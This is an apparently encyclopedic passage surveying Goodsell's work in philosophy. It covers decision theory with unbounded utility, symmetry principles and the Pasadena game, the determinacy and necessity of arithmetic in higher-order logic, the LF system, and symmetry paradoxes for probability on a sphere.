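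In "Decision Theory Unbound", Goodsell explicitly leaves open whether to give up Unbounded Utility or Countable Sure-Thing. The abstract of the *Noûs* paper on PhilArchive states only the aim of showing that unbounded utility is compatible with a desirable decision theory. Goodsell argues for unbounded utility in the dissertation's opening chapter.

To show that DTU is consistent, Goodsell constructs a ranking that satisfies its axioms, using a strategy that Lauwers had applied to weaker theories:

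1. Pick a limit t. Count every utility above t as t, and every utility below −t as −t. Every prospect now has a finite expected utility, which we can call its capped expectation.
2. Rank one prospect at least as high as another if, from some limit onwards, its capped expectation is always at least as great.
3. Check the axioms. If a prospect has finitely many outcomes, a high enough cap makes no difference, so the ranking agrees with expected utility. Mixing two prospects with the same third prospect in the same proportion doesn't change which has the greater capped expectation, as Sure-Thing requires. Moving probability from worse outcomes to better ones never lowers the capped expectation and eventually raises it, as Stochastic Dominance requires.

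A formula in one of the dissertation's footnotes discards large utilities when it should cap them. Suppose a prospect yields 4ⁿ with probability 1/2ⁿ, and an improved version raises every prize by 1. If everything above 16 is discarded, the original scores 2 + 4 = 6, but the improved version scores only 2.5, because its second prize is now 17. The same happens with cutoffs of 64, 256 and so on, so the formula violates Stochastic Dominance. The procedure in the main text avoids this by capping large utilities.

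The ranking so far leaves some pairs of prospects unranked. For example, the capped expectation of the alternating St Petersburg prospect keeps swinging between −2/3 and −1/3 as the limit rises, so the prospect is neither better than, worse than, nor as good as a sure −1/2. To satisfy Totality, Goodsell uses an *ultrafilter*, a set-theoretic device that consistently classifies every set of limits as large or small and never counts a bounded set as large. One prospect then ranks at least as high as another if its capped expectation is at least as great on a large set of limits. Such ultrafilters exist in standard set theory, but the existence proof does not single one out. Lauwers showed that Totality, given the other axioms, is unacceptable to mathematicians who insist on explicit constructions.

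The consistency proof rules out a further contradiction, but DTU leaves much undecided. Goodsell caps gains and losses at different rates to obtain rankings on which the symmetrical St Petersburg prospect is better than every outcome, worse than every outcome, or exactly as good as any chosen outcome.

### Why expected utility theory does not follow

DTU does not even imply that expected utility is the right guide whenever it is defined. Consider a prospect that yields utility n with probability 1/2ⁿ. Its expected utility is

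1/2 × 1 + 1/4 × 2 + 1/8 × 3 + … = 2

But with a cap of 3, its expectation is 1.75, and with a cap of 10 it is about 1.998. For any whole-number cap t, it is 2 − 2/2ᵗ, which is less than 2. A sure utility of 2 has a capped expectation of 2 with any cap of at least 2. So the ranking constructed above places the prospect below a sure 2, although the shortfall is smaller than any positive number. Goodsell also constructs a ranking that ignores differences that shrink to nothing as the cap rises, which makes the two equally good. Both rankings satisfy DTU, so DTU neither implies nor rules out expected utility theory.

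Goodsell concludes that the full theory deserves less confidence than its finite version. Sure-Thing lets us separate one possible outcome from the rest and count its contribution. We can repeat this until no outcomes are left if there are finitely many, but if there are infinitely many we never finish, and the obvious principle for adding up all the contributions at once is Countable Sure-Thing. This removes one argument for the full theory but does not show that the theory is false. Someone who finds it obvious that the prospect is worth 2 can add that as an axiom without contradiction.

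### The affine symmetry principles

DTU leaves much open. *Symmetries of Value* (Goodsell 2025, a preprint of the paper published in *Noûs* in 2026) studies two principles that could extend it. Under *Positive Affine Invariance*, adding the same amount to every utility in two prospects, or multiplying every utility by the same positive number, never changes which prospect is better. Under *Negative Affine Anti-Invariance*, multiplying every utility by the same negative number reverses the ranking, whether or not the same amount is also added to every utility.

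The affine symmetry principles are about replacing the outcomes of gambles with other outcomes. In Goodsell's example, four outcomes called Death, Coal, Cake and Heaven have the same relative spacing as Bread, Cake, Pie and Earthly Utopia. According to Positive Affine Invariance, replacing each outcome on the first list with its counterpart on the second doesn't change the ranking of any two gambles over them. This is a substantial further claim, though it is easy to confuse with the familiar theorem that utility has no fixed zero or unit. The theorem is only about measurement. It lets us give the same outcomes different numbers, just as we can call the freezing point of water 0 degrees Celsius or 32 degrees Fahrenheit.

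Goodsell argues that denying it would mean that something about outcomes matters besides their spacing, and it is hard to say what that could be. The negative principle seems more contentious to me. A cautious person might think that the symmetrical St Petersburg prospect, with its unlimited losses, is worse than any outcome. DTU permits that attitude, but the negative principle rules it out because the prospect is unchanged when all its utilities change sign. If it were worse than 0, it would also have to be better than 0, so it must be worth exactly 0.

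Neither principle follows from DTU, but both are consistent with it. The rankings that Goodsell built with ultrafilters all violate the rule about multiplication, so this result needed a different proof. It starts with an incomplete ranking that respects the symmetries and shows that one can always add a missing comparison without breaking them. Standard set theory then guarantees a complete ranking. (The preprint's starting ranking also discards large utilities, so it has to cap them instead.)

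### What the alternating and Pasadena games are worth

DTU and the symmetry principles together fix the value of the alternating St Petersburg prospect at exactly −1/2. Goodsell proves this from the fact that the game contains a copy of itself:

1. Call the prospect P. It gives a 1/2 chance of −2. Otherwise it yields 4, −8, 16 and so on, which is P with every utility multiplied by −2. So P is an even chance of −2 or of "−2 times P".
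2. Suppose P is better than a sure −1/2. Multiplying by −2 reverses the ranking, so −2 times P is worse than a sure 1.
3. P is then worse than an even chance of −2 or 1. That even chance is worth −1/2, so P is worse than −1/2, which contradicts the supposition.
4. Suppose instead that P is worse than −1/2. Then −2 times P is better than 1, and the same reasoning makes P better than −1/2, which is another contradiction.
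5. By Totality, P is exactly as good as −1/2.

So the symmetrical prospect, which is worth 0, is better than the alternating one by half a unit, although Stochastic Dominance alone could not rank them. The argument doesn't give the ordinary St Petersburg game a finite value. That game is an even chance of 2 or of the same game with every payoff doubled, so if it is better than some utility x, it is also better than x + 1. This is consistent because the game is better than every finite utility.

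The *Pasadena game*, which Harris Nover and Alan Hájek introduced in 2004, yields 2, −2, 8/3, −4 and so on, with probabilities 1/2, 1/4, 1/8, 1/16 and so on. The contributions to its expected utility are

1 − 1/2 + 1/3 − 1/4 + …

In this order the terms add up to the natural logarithm of 2 (ln 2), about 0.69. But the sum depends on the order, and nothing about the game requires this one. Several earlier proposals nevertheless valued the game at ln 2. Goodsell derives that value from DTU and the symmetry principles with one more assumption, *L¹ Continuity*. Under this assumption, if every prospect in a sequence is at least as good as a given prospect, so is the sequence's limit. A sequence approaches a limit in this sense when the expected difference in utility between its prospects and the limit shrinks to zero.

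The proof uses a slightly worse game, which Goodsell calls the Highland Park prospect, with contributions of 1, −1, 1/3, −1/3 and so on. Because the order matters here too, cancelling the terms in pairs doesn't prove that the game is worth 0. Instead, Goodsell shows that making the gains twice as large and half as likely leaves their value unchanged. The losses are twice as large as the gains and half as likely, so they offset the gains exactly, and the game is worth 0. It falls short of the Pasadena game by (1 − 1/2) + (1/3 − 1/4) + …, which is ln 2 in any order because every term is positive. So the Pasadena game is worth ln 2.

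The symmetry principles also support Colyvan's *Relative Expectation Theory*, which compares two prospects by the expected difference between them. If one prospect yields 10 on heads and 0 on tails, and the other yields 6 and 2, the differences are 4 and −2. Their average is 1, so the first prospect is better. The theory can compare two prospects even if neither has an expected utility. It follows from DTU and the symmetry principles when the difference can take only finitely many values. With L¹ Continuity added, it follows in the general case.

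The value of ln 2 for the Pasadena game is less secure than the value of −1/2 for the alternating game, because only the former depends on L¹ Continuity. That assumption implies full expected utility theory, and Goodsell had argued in "Decision Theory Unbound" that this theory should look dubious once Countable Sure-Thing is given up. In *Symmetries of Value*, Goodsell calls L¹ Continuity a very natural addition but does not answer the earlier argument. A reader persuaded by that argument can accept −1/2 but has reason to hesitate over ln 2.

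## Logic, metaphysics and probability

The consistency proofs for DTU assume ordinary mathematics. In the papers on higher-order logic, Goodsell asks whether mathematical truths could be indeterminate or could have been false.

First-order logic, the kind that introductory courses teach, generalises over individual things, as in "every number has a successor". It cannot state in a single sentence the principle of induction, which says that any property that zero has, and that passes from each number to the next, belongs to every number. A first-order theory instead needs a separate axiom for each property that its language can describe. These axioms also hold in interpretations with extra "numbers" beyond the ordinary ones. *Mathematical Determinacy and Internal Categoricity* gives this failure to pin down a single structure as a motive for second-order logic, which can generalise over properties.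 Higher-order logic can also generalise over properties of properties, and so on.

Goodsell uses higher-order logic as a general tool because it can define many of the notions philosophers argue about. Two things are identical if they share every property. A proposition is necessary, in the broadest sense, if it is the same proposition as a tautology. "Being two in number" is a property of properties, which a property has if it has exactly two instances. Given the axioms, proofs can then settle some old questions about number and possibility.

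### Whether arithmetic is determinate

Goodsell (2021), in *Arithmetic is Determinate*, argues that every arithmetical proposition is either determinately true or determinately false. If so, the sentence "there are infinitely many twin primes" cannot express exactly one proposition and still be indeterminate. A different possibility is that the sentence is indeterminate because nothing settles exactly which structure its words describe. Hartry Field raised this possibility in 1998, and Waxman and Warren argue that it threatens every view on which even basic arithmetic is determinate to any significant degree.

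The argument assumes classical logic. It also assumes that whatever is determinately so is so, and that a valid argument with determinately true premises has a determinately true conclusion. Finally, it needs two principles about pluralities, or things taken together. The first, *Persistence*, is that anything that is one of some things is determinately one of them. The second, *Inextensibility*, is that if each of some things is determinately a certain way, then it is determinate that they all are.

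Goodsell defends Persistence with an example from jazz. Perhaps it was indeterminate at some point in 1955 whether Sonny Rollins or John Coltrane was in Miles Davis's quintet. The members were either Davis, Garland, Chambers, Jones and Rollins, or the first four and Coltrane. It is indeterminate which five people were the quintet, but it is determinate that Coltrane is one of the second five and not one of the first.

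Goodsell also assumes that the numbers determinately have their basic properties, including induction, and that distinct numbers are determinately distinct. Otherwise, it might be unclear whether a basket of apples and oranges held more fruit than apples.

Inextensibility may look like the conclusion in disguise. Peano arithmetic, the standard set of axioms, can prove of each number separately that it does not encode a proof of a contradiction from those axioms. But if the axioms are consistent, they cannot prove that no number does. Someone who models determinacy on provability will expect a similar gap. Goodsell replies that Inextensibility alone does not exclude the gap, because it might be indeterminate which things the numbers are. The proof has to rule that out, and it goes roughly as follows:

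1. Take the things that are in fact the numbers, in their actual order. It is determinate of any two of them whether they are distinct and which comes first.
2. General claims about these things are determinate too. A counterexample to such a claim is determinately a counterexample. If there is none, each of the things determinately fits the claim, and by Inextensibility it is determinate that they all do.
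3. These things determinately obey the basic principles for numbers. Induction is the hard case, and Goodsell proves it by showing that each of them can determinately be reached from the first by a finite chain of successors.
4. Richard Dedekind proved that any two structures obeying these principles match, member for member and in the same order. So it is determinate that the numbers, whichever things they are, match the things in step 1, and the same arithmetical sentences are true of both.

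The 2021 version defines arithmetical sentences using only the order of the numbers, so strictly speaking it leaves out addition and multiplication, and therefore statements about twin primes. In *Arithmetic is Necessary*, Goodsell (2024) points out this gap and includes both operations. This is straightforward because sums and products can be built up one successor at a time.

A more serious complaint, as *Securing Arithmetical Determinacy* (2024) explains it, is that stronger logics only move the indeterminacy up a level, because they assume that the notions needed to formulate them are determinate. A critic could say that the phrase "some things" has several acceptable interpretations. Goodsell's theorem might then hold on each of them, even if the sentence about twin primes were true on some and false on others. So the theorem does not answer Waxman and Warren, and Goodsell grants that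 it does not bear directly on their debate. But their opponents need something like it, since settling what the words mean would not help if the proposition they expressed were indeterminate.

A second version of the proof is for nominalists, who deny that there are numbers and may think that only finitely many things exist. It follows Gottlob Frege's suggestion that quantifiers can serve as numbers, so that zero is the property of having no instances, one is the property of having exactly one, and so on. Goodsell assumes that, for each finite number, there could have been that many things. If there could not have been two things, being two in number and being three in number would both be impossible. The logic treats necessarily equivalent properties as identical, so two would equal three and there would be only finitely many numbers.

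This version has the stronger conclusion that no arithmetical truth could have been false, in the broadest sense of "could". Goodsell reports that the first version's assumptions do not yield the same result for set theory, even if the sets determinately satisfy the standard axioms.

### Necessity from weaker premises

The proof for nominalists relies on *Rigid Comprehension*, the principle that every property has the same instances as some modally fixed property. For example, being a bandmate of Davis is not modally fixed, but it has the same instances as being one of the particular people who were his bandmates, which is. In *Arithmetic is Necessary*, Goodsell replaces this principle with *Countable Boolean Completeness*. An *upper bound* of a list of properties is a property that anything with one of the listed properties must have. The new principle says that every countable list of properties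 has a least upper bound, meaning one that entails all the other upper bounds. The least upper bound of red and blue is the property of being red or blue. An infinite list of properties can't be written out and joined with "or" in this way, so the existence of its least upper bound has to be assumed.

Goodsell applies it to the properties of being 0, being 1, being 2 and so on, which have a least upper bound, B. Each number necessarily has B, and so does its successor. So "having a successor with B" is another upper bound, and B must entail it. Necessarily, then, zero has B and the successor of anything with B also has B, so by induction every number must have B.

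Now suppose that each actual number necessarily has some property X. Then X is also an upper bound, so B entails it, and it is necessary that every number has X, so there could not have been an extra number without it. This step replaces Inextensibility, and the rest of the proof needs only classical higher-order logic and K, a very weak logic of necessity. It follows that each arithmetical sentence is either necessarily true or necessarily false, provided that zero could fail to be a successor and different numbers could have different successors. Otherwise, the usual axioms of arithmetic would be impossible. *Finitary Upper Logicism* also derives the necessity of arithmetic, but from a plural logic with the stronger modal axioms of S5.

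An opponent who accepts the background logic must reject Countable Boolean Completeness. Goodsell uses it only in the step about X, and cites a theorem of Andrew Bacon and Cian Dorr that the necessity of arithmetic cannot be derived without it. One motive for rejecting it is the view, which attracts some philosophers, that whatever a suitable axiom system cannot refute is possible. By Kurt Gödel's first incompleteness theorem, any consistent system of this kind leaves some arithmetical sentence undecided, so on this view both the sentence and its negation are possible. Bacon and Dorr had asked whether their theory *Classicism*, which identifies provably equivalent propositions, could be combined with both this view and Boolean Completeness for lists of any size. Goodsell's result shows that it cannot. The opponent's alternative seems coherent, but the opponent has to explain why a principle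 that is trivial for finite lists should fail for a list as simple as being 0, being 1, being 2 and so on.

### LF as a foundation for science

*LF*, the paper by Goodsell and Yli-Vakkuri, proposes a single standard for what follows from the hypotheses of any science. Every expression in its language has a type. There are two basic types, one for names of individuals and one for sentences, and for any two types there is also a type of functions from the first to the second. A property of individuals, for example, is a function from individuals to propositions. The only basic constants are versions of "every", one for each type. The paper defines negation, identity, necessity and the numbers in these terms.

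Besides the usual rules for reasoning with "every", "not" and functions, the system has four characteristic rules.

| Rule | Content |
|---|---|
| Intensionality | If two sentences are provable from each other by logic alone, they express the same proposition |
| Function Extensionality | Functions that have the same value for every input are identical |
| Choice | If everything is related in a certain way to something, some function assigns each thing one of the things it is related to |
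| Potential Infinity | For each finite number, it is not contradictory that there are at least that many individuals, or that many propositions |

Intensionality is weaker than the corresponding rule in Leon Henkin's standard system of 1950, which identifies any two propositions that are both true or both false. Henkin's rule leaves only two propositions, and Goodsell and Yli-Vakkuri object that this makes probability theory impossible. When a fair coin is tossed, the probability that it lands both heads and tails is 0, the probability of heads is 1/2, and the probability of heads or tails is 1, so there must be at least three propositions.

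Together with the other rules, the modest-sounding Potential Infinity implies that infinitely many things actually exist. This is because LF proves the *Barcan formula*, which implies that if there could have been something of a certain kind, there is something that could have been of that kind. So if there could have been a thousand distinct things, there are a thousand things that could have been distinct. Since identical things are necessarily identical, these thousand things are distinct.

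The Barcan formula is contentious. Someone who died childless could have had a child, but it is hard to say which existing thing could have been that child. In *Arithmetic is Determinate*, Goodsell avoided the corresponding principle for determinacy because it was much less secure than its converse. LF also proves that every sentence in purely logical vocabulary is necessarily true or necessarily false. LF defines its numbers in that vocabulary, so the necessity of arithmetic follows immediately. The separate papers on arithmetic are still useful to anyone who finds LF too strong.

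Set theory, the usual foundation for mathematics, has one basic kind of object, sets, and uses them to represent everything else. The number 2, for example, is usually the set whose members are 0 and 1. In LF, 2 is the property of having two instances, which is what we use when we count. Sets with the same members are always identical, whereas LF can distinguish properties that have the same instances. LF is consistent if ZFC, the standard set theory, is consistent. It has the same consistency strength as Henkin's system, which Goodsell describes as much weaker than set theory in this respect, so LF alone cannot replace all of set theory. But a set theorist could add the usual axioms as hypotheses and use LF to work out what follows from them.

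Goodsell and Yli-Vakkuri also want LF to serve as a foundation for semantics, the study of meaning and truth. Their chapter "A Categorical Theory of Truth" proposes a theory which entails that Alfred Tarski's definition of truth is correct. Tarski defined truth for a formal language step by step, so that a sentence such as "A and B" is true if both its parts are. A theory is *categorical* if all its interpretations have the same structure. Dedekind showed this for arithmetic with full induction. The chapter appeared in *Language, Truth, and Reality* (Laitinen, Keinänen et al. 2025), a collection in honour of the philosopher Panu Raatikainen. The planned book *Logical Foundations* was not among the publications on Goodsell's website in May 2026, so it had probably not yet appeared.

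### A random point on a sphere

Suppose a device at the centre of a hollow sphere emits a particle in a random direction. *Symmetry* is the intuitively appealing principle that the particle is equally likely to land in any two regions that differ only by a rotation. In 2022, Yoaav Isaacs, Alan Hájek and John Hawthorne argued from Symmetry that some chances are imprecise and that it can be rational to have imprecise degrees of belief.

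Isaacs, Hájek and Hawthorne's most powerful argument uses a mathematical paradox. In 1947 Raphael Robinson proved that the surface of a sphere divides into four sets of points, A, B, C and D, such that B can be rotated to cover B, C and D together, and C can be rotated to cover A, B and C together. These sets are so scattered that they have no area in the ordinary sense. If they have precise probabilities, Symmetry makes B as likely as everything outside A, so the probabilities of A and B add up to 1. By the same reasoning, so do those of C and D. The four probabilities then total 2 instead of 1. Isaacs, Hájek and Hawthorne conclude that some sets have no precise probability, and suggest using intervals instead. Each of the four sets would have the interval from 0 to 1.

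In *Symmetry, Invariance, and Imprecise Probability*, Goodsell and Nebel reply that the paradox arises even without numerical probabilities. They use *Additivity*, the principle that adding the same non-overlapping region to two others doesn't change which is more likely. By Symmetry, B is as likely as B, C and D together. Adding A to both makes A and B together as likely as the whole sphere, so C and D together must be as likely as the empty set. But the same reasoning, starting from C, makes C and D together as likely as the whole sphere, so the particle is no more likely to land somewhere than nowhere.

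Imprecise probabilities therefore don't reconcile Symmetry with Additivity, because the interval proposal gives up Additivity. Without Additivity, precise probabilities can satisfy Symmetry too, so the argument for imprecision needs some further reason to prefer intervals.

Goodsell and Nebel would rather give up Symmetry, partly because of what it implies about bets. Anyone who accepts it should think that a prize if the particle lands in B is as good as the same prize if it lands in B, C or D. But the second bet pays whenever the first does, and also in C and D. The two can be equally good only if the chance of landing in C or D adds nothing to a bet's value. A similar pair of bets shows that the chance of landing in A or B adds nothing either, although the particle must land somewhere. Goodsell, who defends symmetry principles for utility, therefore rejects this one for probability. Rejecting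 it fits well with Stochastic Dominance, which would make the two bets equally good if Symmetry were true.

Timothy Williamson used a related principle in 2007 against *Regularity*, the view that everything possible is more likely than a contradiction. An endless run of heads starting with the first toss seems as likely as one starting with the second. But the run from the first toss also requires that toss to land heads, which halves its probability. The probability must therefore equal half of itself, so it is zero. Goodsell and Nebel object that unrestricted Symmetry and Additivity are inconsistent even without Regularity, so these principles can't be used to refute it.

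This reply is less effective than the one to Isaacs and colleagues. Williamson's argument involves only events with ordinary probabilities, and Goodsell and Nebel concede that a version restricted to such events avoids the paradox. They say only that the restricted principles put less pressure on a defender of Regularity. Someone who wants to restrict Symmetry because of strange sets like Robinson's has no obvious reason to doubt that it holds for runs of heads.

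They also construct a better argument for imprecision from *Invariance*, the principle that rotating two regions together never changes which is more likely. Invariance is consistent with Additivity, but not if every two regions are comparable in likelihood. Suppose B is at least as likely as C. Some rotation of both makes C cover A, B and C and puts B inside D, so D alone is at least as likely as the other three together. A further rotation makes A at least as likely as B, C and D together. Both can be true only if B and C are no more likely than the empty set. But then their rotations are no more likely either, and together those rotations cover the whole sphere.

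Goodsell and Nebel resist the conclusion that some regions are not comparable, because they think it conflicts with everyday judgements of what is likely. If the sphere is divided into a thousand equal segments and all but one are painted red, the particle is likely to land on red. Together with a few plausible principles about the word "likely", Invariance then implies that B is more likely than the unpainted segment. Yet there are a thousand separate rotations of B, each more likely than one segment, so together they would be more likely than the whole sphere. Goodsell and Nebel therefore think Invariance is probably false. They admit that the alternative is strange, because if all regions are comparable, some pairs must change their order of likelihood when rotated.

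### Counterfactuals, knowledge, space and belief

In "Tossing Morgenbesser's Coin" (abstract on PhilArchive), Goodsell argues that even if one event has no causal influence on another, it does not follow that the second would have been the same without the first. In the Morgenbesser's coin thought experiment, someone declines to bet on heads, and an indeterministic coin then lands heads. Most people say that the person would have won by betting, because the bet would have had no effect on the toss. Goodsell uses a closely related case to argue that this inference is mistaken.

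Goodsell, Hawthorne and Yli-Vakkuri (2024), in *Unknowable Truths*, argue against verificationism, the view that every truth can be known. Alonzo Church proposed the classic argument in 1945. If p is a truth that nobody knows, then "p, and nobody knows p" is also true, but nobody could know it, because knowing the first half would make the second half false. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Fitch's Paradox of Knowability* reports that many philosophers have found it strange that such a quick proof could defeat sophisticated versions of the view. Goodsell and colleagues agree that the proof falls short, because it assumes that anyone who knows a conjunction knows each half, which Church doubted because he thought a fool might not.

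Their own argument avoids the assumption. It uses a true proposition, α, that entails every truth, so α could not have been true if anything had been different. Consider "either α, or nobody ever knows anything and the sun has a mass of exactly x kilograms". This is true for every x, because α is true. If verificationism is right, somebody could know it. In that situation somebody knows something, so the second half is false and α must be true. But then nothing differs from how things actually are, so somebody actually knows the proposition. The same reasoning applies to every x, and there are far too many values of x for somebody to know all these propositions plausibly. Most steps also hold in intuitionistic logic, which many verificationists prefer, and the conclusion there is nearly as bad for them. The argument depends on there being a proposition like α, but Goodsell and colleagues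 regard this as much less controversial than the full logic that Church used.

"What is an Extended Simple Region?" is about regions of space that are bigger than a point but have no smaller regions as parts. Philosophers had mostly assumed that such regions are intrinsically extended. Goodsell, Duncan and Miller offer an alternative because, according to the abstract on PhilArchive, hardly anyone had examined that assumption. In "Morality Does Not Encroach", Goodsell and Hawthorne argue from general principles about belief and justification that moral and epistemic demands cannot always agree, which weakens a main motive for thinking that morality affects which beliefs are justified.
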